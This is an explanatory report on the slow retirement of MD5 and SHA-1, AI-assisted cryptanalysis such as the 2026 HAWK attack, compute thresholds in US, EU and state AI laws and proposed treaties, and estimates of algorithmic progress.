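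In 1996, Dobbertin advised replacing MD5 with SHA-1 or RIPEMD-160. These three functions form a small sample that was chosen without hindsight. Researchers produced an actual collision for MD5 8 years later and for SHA-1 after 21 years. Nobody has published a collision attack on full RIPEMD-160 that beats brute force. Three functions are too few to give a rate, but they give a more balanced picture than MD5 alone.

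There is also a bias in the other direction, because today's standards are the designs that survived review, and people forget most of those that did not. SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, had passed several rounds of NIST's evaluation when researchers broke it in 2022. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) notes that the attack took an hour on an ordinary PC. Somebody who looked only at finished standards would conclude that the computation needed to break a design hardly ever falls sharply. A fair sample would include every design that experts thought sound at some date and follow all of them.

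The partial attacks of 1993 and 1996 gave some warning that MD5 would fail. But such attacks are common, and many never lead to a practical break. Cryptographers have long had attacks on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128, the standard cipher for encrypting data, without coming close to a practical attack on the full cipher. The evidence in 1996 was enough to justify leaving MD5, but not to predict that the computation needed to attack it would fall by a factor of 17 million.

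### The retirement of MD5

In the two years after Wang's talk, researchers embedded random-looking collisions in software, certificates and documents. Stevens describes these as working proofs of concept but not very convincing threats, because the two files had to be identical except for a short random-looking part.

In 2007 Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger removed that restriction. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker picks two different beginnings, such as two different names, and then computes endings that give both files the same hash. This is much closer to what a forger needs, but it takes more computation. Stevens puts the work at 2^49 operations in 2007 and 2^39 from 2009 on. The figure of 2^16 that people quote for MD5 therefore understates the work of forgery by a factor of about eight million. But 2^39 operations is still practical. Wang's team used roughly that many for each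 of its collisions in 2004.

The most exposed users were certificate authorities, the companies that sign websites' certificates. A browser accepts a certificate from any authority it trusts, so one careless authority endangers every website. Some authorities kept using MD5 after the 2007 result. Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues wrote in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5* that some of them had decided the practical obstacles to an attack were too high, while others did not know of the danger. The main obstacle, which Swimmer and Poritz had relied on in 2004, was that a forger has to know in advance what the authority will add to the certificate.

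Those details were predictable at one commercial authority. On 3 November 2008 the team obtained an ordinary website certificate from it whose signature was also valid on a second certificate they had prepared. The second certificate made its holder a certificate authority, so the team could have issued certificates for any website. They had dated it to expire in 2004 and kept its private key under tight control.

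On 30 December, the day the attack was announced, Finney (2008) summarised its requirements in *MD5 considered harmful today*. The main computation took 18 hours on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, and a second stage took 3 to 10 hours on a PC. The team spent $657 on certificates and needed four weekends to get the timing right. Van Oorschot and Wiener had estimated that a comparable forgery would cost $10 million and take 24 days.

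The team had also collected 30,000 website certificates, and about 9,000 of them carried MD5 signatures, more than four years after Wang's announcement and twelve after Dobbertin's. Finney reports that a single authority, RapidSSL, had issued 97% of the 9,000. Only six authorities in the collection still used MD5 in 2008. Most of the industry had moved to other hash functions, so the overall proportion of nearly a third, which people often quote as a measure of how far the industry lagged, mainly reflects one high-volume seller. One of the other five authorities still using MD5 bore the name of RSA Data Security, whose research laboratory had advised customers against MD5 in 1996.

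The forgery persuaded certificate authorities to stop using MD5 after twelve years of warnings had failed to. Stevens and colleagues withheld their method until the authorities had time to change, and report that the authorities responded "swiftly and adequately". The team was judging its own strategy, but Finney had given a good reason to expect it to work. The attack needed both new mathematics and a lot of hardware, so criminals were unlikely to repeat it within months. Once an authority stopped issuing MD5 certificates, nobody could use that authority for the attack, and the certificates it had already issued were safe.

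Official guidance came later still, in March 2011, when the main internet standards body published Turner and Chen's document declaring MD5 unacceptable for digital signatures. The document replaced the security section of Rivest's specification, which still contained his conjecture about collisions more than six years after Wang's team had disproved it. Turner and Chen saw no urgent need to remove MD5 from uses such as HMAC, though they advised against it in new designs.

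In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, espionage software that could pass itself off as a Windows update. Its makers had used a chosen-prefix collision to forge a Microsoft signature, which was possible because one of Microsoft's licensing services still signed with MD5. Certificate authorities had responded to the 2008 demonstration, but Microsoft had not changed this service, which few people thought of as a certificate authority. Flame's makers had also used a variant of the attack that no academic had published. Published estimates give the least computation publicly known to be enough for an attack, and somebody else may know of an attack that needs less.

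### The retirement of SHA-1

NIST acted much earlier on SHA-1. In August 2004, days after Wang's talk and before anyone had published an attack on the full function, it announced that it planned to phase out SHA-1 by 2010. It cited advances in technology, not a flaw in the design. Lenstra thought designers could plan for the loss of security caused by such advances but not for the discovery of design flaws, and NIST's plan happened to leave a margin for the latter. The first actual collision appeared in 2017, seven years after anyone following the original timetable would have stopped using SHA-1.

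Many users of SHA-1 had not replaced it by 2010, when its phase-out was meant to end. NIST itself let US agencies go on creating SHA-1 signatures until the end of 2013, and in 2022 it set the end of 2030 as the date for removing SHA-1 from its remaining uses. By then the phase-out will have taken 26 years instead of the planned six.

AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to come into general use. The 15 years between Dobbertin's warning and the official ban on MD5 signatures fit that range. Replacement is slow partly because every program that checks a signature has to support the new function before anyone can safely stop using the old one, so the slowest users hold back the rest.

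### AI-assisted cryptanalysis in 2026

A small community of specialists found all these attacks. In 2026, AI models began to find new attacks themselves, and the best-known example can be compared with MD5.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. It was in the third round of a NIST competition. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The number needed to attack MD5 fell by a similar factor in 2004.

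The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the factor of 67 million applies only to the smallest version of HAWK. Anthropic describes the result as halving the effective key size, so the reduction in work is different for each version. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 challenges in a few hours on one server. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK would then lose most of its advantage over its competitors. MD5 could not be repaired in this way because its output length is fixed.

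Anthropic says that finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing charges. The person who supervised the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and gave mostly organisational advice. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Lenstra saw no mechanism that governed the pace of such discoveries, but the $100,000 figure suggests that money may now influence it. That figure is for one successful search, though, and does not show how much a company would have to spend on average to get a similar result.

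HAWK's designers give a more modest account. One of them, Léo Ducas, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. His colleague Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thought in retrospect that only a modest step had been missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week, and a separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route. HAWK would probably have been broken soon even without Mythos. The result is still important, because the last step in an attack can take years. MD5 was also thought to be one step from a full collision in 1996, eight years before one was found.

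The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition within weeks of the public announcement, which they could do because nobody depended on it. MD5, by contrast, was already in products all over the world when the first serious warnings came.

Anthropic's other results were much smaller, at least in practical terms. The table compares them with the year's other prominent attack, which was on an encryption scheme called Classic McEliece.

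| Target | Reduction in attack work | Can anyone run the attack? | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | From 2^64 to 2^38 | Yes | Claude found it, with occasional human guidance |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times | No | Claude found it almost without help |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices, 13 of 24 rounds | From 2^86 to under an hour on a desktop computer | Yes | Claude found it |
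| SHA-1 | Less than 10 times | Collisions were already feasible | Claude found it |
| Classic McEliece, recognising a public key | From at least 2^298 to between 2^114 and 2^124 | No | Humans found the method; AI checked and refined it |

The selection problem with MD5 applies here too. HAWK made headlines because it had the largest drop among practical attacks on a complete design. On SHA-1, which cryptographers had studied for decades, the model gained less than a factor of ten. Anthropic also helped academics build CryptanalysisBench, a fixed collection of ciphers on which anyone can test a model. Results on a fixed list would be better evidence of how often AI finds a serious weakness, because they would include the failures.

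Checking a result can also take longer than finding it. The HAWK attack was easy to verify because it produces a key that either works or does not. The AES attack cannot be checked by running it, because the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. Claude developed it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If models produce many such results, published estimates of the computation an attack needs may lag behind what the models have found because people have not had time to check.

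Classic McEliece shows that even a very large reduction in the work an attack requires can leave a design unbroken. It descends from the oldest public-key encryption scheme that experts still consider safe against quantum computers. In August 2026, *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026) described a much faster way to tell one of its public keys from random data. The improvement is far larger than the one for HAWK, but the attack still takes 2^114 operations, which is out of reach. *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that it would also need at least 13 exabytes of working memory. Recognising a key does not break it, and the designers had never promised that their keys would look random.

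The result did lead to more serious attacks. Later that month Saarinen (2026), in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, estimated that recovering a secret key would take between about 2^127 and 2^145 operations, depending on the version. Each of the five estimates is below NIST's reference level for the security claimed for that version. But the estimates depend on unproved assumptions and leave out the work of moving data in and out of memory, which could be very large. *Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that, as of October, nobody had recovered a key at any of the real sizes. It also cites a September note in which Germany's information security agency, Dobbertin's employer in 1996, said that the published results do not yet allow a practical attack on the versions it recommends.

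AI played only a supporting role in the McEliece result. Ivezic reports that Ghoshal and colleagues said they found the main ideas by trial and error, without AI. They used OpenAI's Codex to check the results, draft some proofs and improve the cost estimates. Ivezic expects other experts to dispute the cost estimates most.

In November Anthropic published further papers, this time on the mathematics behind two encryption standards that NIST has already adopted to protect against quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack weakens the standards only slightly and poses no risk to data today.

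### Restricted disclosure

Until December, the companies had published what they found. On 2 December, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

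Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected systems. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said that NIST's new quantum-resistant standards are unaffected because these rest on different mathematics, which suggests that the weaknesses are in the older public-key systems those standards will replace.

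Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much an attack would cost. Geller (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. The companies' statement two days later is consistent with this, since a weakness can greatly lower the cost of an attack and still leave it impractical. But somebody probably now knows a cheaper attack than any in the public literature, as was the case with Flame.

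Klima's work gives some idea of how long such secrecy can last. He found his own way to produce MD5 collisions within seven months of seeing Wang's examples. The December statement gives rivals much less to work from, since it includes no example and names no target, but rivals can learn from it that there is something to find and that AI models can find it. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI accept this, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

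Secrecy is useful only if people use the time to replace the weak systems. In 2008 that meant persuading six certificate authorities to change their procedures. The systems that now need replacing are spread across much of the internet, and NIST estimates that such a change usually takes 10 to 20 years. Secrecy may also remove the pressure to act. In September AI Frontiers had warned that if a laboratory broke public-key encryption, a government might swear it to secrecy and the public might never find out. The public at least learned from the December announcements that weaknesses exist, but the announcements included nothing like the forged certificate of 2008, which persuaded companies that had not acted on years of written warnings.

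The two companies' timetable is the best public clue to how seriously they take their findings. They had planned to finish moving their systems to the new standards several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems sooner.

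## How fixed compute numbers entered AI law, 2023 to 2026

President Biden set a threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order on AI in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, but California, New York and Illinois have since written the same figure into their own laws. The EU chose a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and has kept it.

### Two federal rules

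Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about planned and ongoing training and explain how they protected the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not limit what a company could train or release, and it applied regardless of a company's revenue.

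The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second and very fast internal networks. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Both thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce chose others.

No publicly known model had used 10^26 operations in 2023, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, but that many of the rules it had called for stayed in place until the responsible agencies withdrew them.

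A few days before leaving office, the Biden administration had used the number again, in an export rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. Companies would generally have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the weights were already public. This went further than the 2023 order, because crossing the threshold restricted what a company could do with its model. In May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework.

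### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The final law, published in July 2024, places extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The total includes compute used for anything the developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

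The Commission can classify a model below the line as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A company whose model is above the line can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is an exception, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Caputo still expected the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff in the article and the regulator has limited staff.

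A company has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, whatever the company's revenue, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

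The EU's figure was a tenth of the American one, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, already exceeded it. The compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the gap between the two figures amounted to about a year and a half of growth.

The figure has not changed since. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to fix problems in applying it, and postponed some deadlines for other kinds of AI system. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 and marks no change to the article.

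*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, as *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) noted. The scientific panel met on 23 November to discuss its work on evaluations and several kinds of risk, but the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no new figure.

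France and Germany were pushing to raise the compute threshold, while the MD5 comparison suggests lowering it as algorithms improve. Companies train more models above any fixed threshold every year, and those companies have a reason to want it raised.

### The state laws

California first tried to combine the federal figure with a minimum training cost. Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Because a model had to meet both the compute and cost conditions, the bill's scope would have narrowed as chips improved and 10^26 operations became cheaper. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the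 large ones it covered.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 compute threshold but replaces the training-cost test with one based on the developer's revenue. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification.

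Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and must not punish whistleblowers. Large developers must also publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

In its findings for SB 53, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the legislature accepted that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. It therefore did not treat 10^26 as the point where danger begins. It acknowledged Newsom's 2024 objection but left the matter for later.

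New York's RAISE Act was broader at first. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models, according to JD Supra. It also covered distilled models if the computation for them cost more than $5 million. Distillation means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

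Hochul had signed the law on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law now defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the definition has no separate clause for distilled models. New York had been the only one of the three states with a rule for capable models that take little compute of their own, and it dropped that rule for uniformity. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

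Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). They must also pay for an annual independent audit, which no other American law requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

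| Instrument | Threshold | What counts | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Training; no counting method given | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | All work before deployment meant to improve capabilities | None | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 operations | Training, for models whose weights are not public | None | Rescinded in May 2025, before companies had to comply |
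| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Closely follows California | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Closely follows California | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

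McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois figure to the revoked federal order. Copying the figure is practical because a company that operates in all three states needs only one compute count. But the figure was nearly three years old when Illinois adopted it, and the Commerce Secretary had been expected to replace it.

The revenue test keeps the heaviest duties off small companies even if cheaper chips let them cross 10^26 operations, but it doesn't account for better algorithms. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would also count as small, however large its models were.

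### Thresholds in proposed treaties

The laws in force mostly require information and safety work. Several proposed international agreements would ban training outright above a set amount of compute, but the amounts differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. The strictest of the four is a draft by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table uses the speed of Nvidia's A100 chip.

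| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring begins | Ban begins | A100 chips needed to reach the ban in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 5,300 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | No figure | 10^25 FLOP | 53,000 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 5.3 million |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 5.3 million |

The strictest proposed ban would start at a hundredth of the compute at which a company in California has to publish its first report, and the most lenient at ten times the California threshold. At the growth rates of the early 2020s, the compute used in the largest training runs would take four to five years to grow by the thousandfold difference between the two proposals.

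Some proposals limit speed as well as total compute. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters that perform more than 10^19 FLOP per second. A cluster at that limit would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would constrain most developers more than the limit on total compute. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so reaching the same total would take about four months. Scher and colleagues would also ban further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 FLOP.

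A low compute threshold is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that inspectors could find most data centres with at least 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, largely from satellite images of their cooling equipment, if nobody was trying to hide them. Smaller data centres look increasingly like other commercial buildings, but 1,000 H100s at full speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks. Inspectors could not count on finding every such site, so the strictest ban depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards. Their 10,000-chip figure is based on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

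### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators would ideally identify the most capable models by testing them, but they can't test a model before it exists. A company can estimate training compute in advance because it has to decide how many chips to reserve. The AI Act relies on this. According to one of its recitals, developers plan their compute before training and will therefore know early that they will cross the threshold.

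Compute is also a single number that a developer can easily calculate from its own records. Risk has no comparable measure, and two experts may assess the same model differently. The number of users is as easy to count as compute, but only after release.

Cost was at least as important politically. Training compute is expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities, start-ups and individual researchers without a special exemption for each. Supporters of SB 53 told the California Legislature that the bill would reach only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Heim and Koessler list the link between compute and cost as an advantage of compute thresholds because it keeps the regulatory burden on the companies best able to bear it.

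The remaining reason is that outsiders can check the figure, at least in principle. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so they could confirm a developer's count without seeing its data or code. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US under Biden's order and the UK had all relied on what developers chose to report. None had an independent technical way to check that a reported figure was right, or that a company had declared every training run. Chips that securely count their own operations would help, but Ansari says they still need research. For now, a regulator who doubts a training count has to ask for records.

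### Filter or measure of risk

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for a limited purpose. They argue that a threshold should ensure that regulators know about the models most likely to matter and that their developers put enough resources into understanding the risks. The choice of safeguards is a separate decision that should depend on tests of the model itself. A law may require precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary.

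The AI Act largely fits this description, and so did the 2023 order. The state laws fit it in what they require, which is mostly disclosure. They leave developers to look for the actual danger. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines that danger by its results, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The states differ from the EU in deciding whom to cover, because they use the compute number as a definition rather than as evidence. A European regulator can bring in a worrying model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but under the state definitions a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities.

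The treaty proposals depart furthest from using compute as a filter, because a ban at 10^24 FLOP would apply based on compute alone, without any test. One argument for this between rival governments is that inspectors can count chips and measure electricity in another country more easily than they can examine its secret models.

The best-known objection to all such thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. It argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments had written would probably fail to reduce risk. Small recent models often outperform much larger older ones. *Beyond Training* summarizes the argument as saying that the relationship is neither stable nor monotonic, so more compute need not mean more risk, and that much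 depends on how people use a model after its release.

More training compute reliably lowers a model's average error, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could hardly add or multiply. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the ability rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Either way, nobody who had seen only the smaller models could have said where to set a compute threshold for arithmetic, and setting one for dangerous abilities poses the same problem.

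Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which is to act as a filter. They accept that the link between compute and risk will weaken, but they expect this to happen gradually. They argue that a filter only has to be better than the other measures available before training, and they think none of those is nearly as good as compute.

The reply that a threshold is a filter works well when the threshold catches a harmless model, because running some evaluations and filing some reports is a tolerable burden for the developer. Hooker's objection is strongest when the threshold misses a dangerous model, and the reply does not answer it there, because the closer look that was supposed to correct the error never happens. The EU's power to classify models below the line partly answers the objection, but the Commission first has to learn that a particular model deserves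 attention, and it has no simple count to guide it below 10^25 FLOP.

Neither side thinks compute measures risk. They disagree about how long it will remain a useful clue to risk, which depends largely on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls.

### What a training count leaves out

Lawmakers and their advisers disagreed about which stages of training to count toward compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Other companies may also fine-tune a model after its release, which would mean recalculating the total each time. The EU and the states included the later stages. That choice has turned out well, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training to train models that reason at length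 before answering.

Counting the compute used in later stages does not measure how much those stages improve the model, though. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If a developer pre-trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and adds 1% for fine-tuning, the official count rises by 10^23 FLOP. But the model may perform as well as one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP without those improvements.

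None of the laws counts inference, the computation a model performs each time somebody uses it. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. The total for all users over a popular model's lifetime can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, but it mainly reflects how much people use the model. The model's ability on a particular task depends on how much compute goes into that task, which a user can increase by letting it reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best result. *Beyond Training* notes that this sometimes takes as much compute as a small training run. Two people can therefore get quite different levels of capability from the same model, a difference that its training compute doesn't reflect.

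Caputo raised this problem in January 2025, soon after the first reasoning models appeared. The AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for a model's training, and Caputo thought regulators would have to stretch those words quite far to cover reasoning at the time of use. The recital on what counts has the odd result that operations used to generate synthetic data with one model are added to the count for the new model being trained, while operations from a customer running the same model for just as long to solve a problem are not counted.

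*Beyond Training*, which appeared in September 2026, compared how the AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory approach treat inference, and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference compute. It did not cover the American states, whose definitions also count only compute used for training and later modifications of the model. Once a model has crossed the compute threshold in training, many of the resulting duties do concern its use, such as the duty to report serious incidents. Under the state laws, a model that stays below the threshold in training brings no such duties, however much compute its users use on each task.

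An inference threshold would be much harder to apply. Training a large model is one long job by one identifiable company, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, often from software. The company that runs a model may be neither the one that trained it nor the one that uses it. Recording who asks for what would also intrude on users' privacy, which recording a training run does not. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can run it on their own machines, where no provider sees the requests.

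## How fast the compute needed for a capability has fallen, 2024 to 2026

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.6× to about 60× a year. At 3× a year, the training compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A tenfold fall takes almost five years at the lowest estimated rate and less than seven months at the highest.

Estimates differ mostly because researchers measure different things, though the data are also poor. The low estimates come from training small models. The high ones come from comparing the models that reached a given test score with the least compute in consecutive years. The second method is more relevant to a legal threshold, but the evidence for the highest estimates is weak.

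### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The cleanest way to measure the fall in compute is to train one model with an old method and another with a new one until both perform equally well, then divide the first amount of compute by the second. If the old method took 6 × 10^18 FLOP and the new one 2 × 10^18, the gain is 3×. Doing this at the scale of a leading model would cost about as much as training that model, so researchers keep these experiments small.

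Most estimates therefore use models that companies have already released. Anson Ho, who co-wrote several of these estimates, described two approaches in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. One is to choose a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them, whose slope is the rate of progress. Such lines often have only a handful of points, and some give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

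The other approach is to assume an equation that links performance to compute and release date, and fit it to all the models at once. This uses more of the data, but the estimated rate will be wrong if the equation is. Both approaches need figures for training compute, which many companies keep secret.

Researchers also have to choose a measure of performance. Some use loss, which for a language model is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. Others use benchmarks, standard tests such as sets of exam questions. Loss figures go back more than a decade, whereas most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. But lawmakers care about what a model can do, which benchmarks measure more directly.

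### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

The figure of 3× a year, which many later writers took as their starting point, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss on standard collections of text. Their equation builds on a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are constants. A larger N or D lowers the loss, and training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. To represent progress, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the release date, so that a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and training text. If the first factor doubles every T_N months and the second every T_D months, the compute needed halves every T months,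 where 1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this equation. Their preferred one gave a halving every 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×. The 95% interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.4× down to 1.8× a year. The conference version of their paper gave a much wider interval, from about 2 to 22 months, or from 64× down to 1.5× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a rate of roughly 2× to 6× a year, which matches the earlier, narrower interval, so policymakers who read only that report will think the rate is better known than it is.

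The study covers only pre-training and cannot separate better methods from better data. It also assumes that all developers at a given date are equally efficient, which Ho now calls clearly false. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times too fast, and describes the argument as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The estimated rate implies a total gain of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues found no gain that large between any two models in their data. They warned that some new methods may do little for small models, and said they had no compelling evidence that anyone could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one.

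### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions had produced the 22,000× reduction. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the period, changing one component at a time. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so using all the changes together reduced compute by only 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected from multiplying the individual savings. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76×, far short of 22,000×.

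Their explanation is that the largest gains are scale-dependent, meaning that the advantage of the new method grows with the amount of compute. The main example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which began to replace an older design called the LSTM in 2017. In their experiments, the loss of both designs fell towards a floor of 1.9 as compute C increased:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

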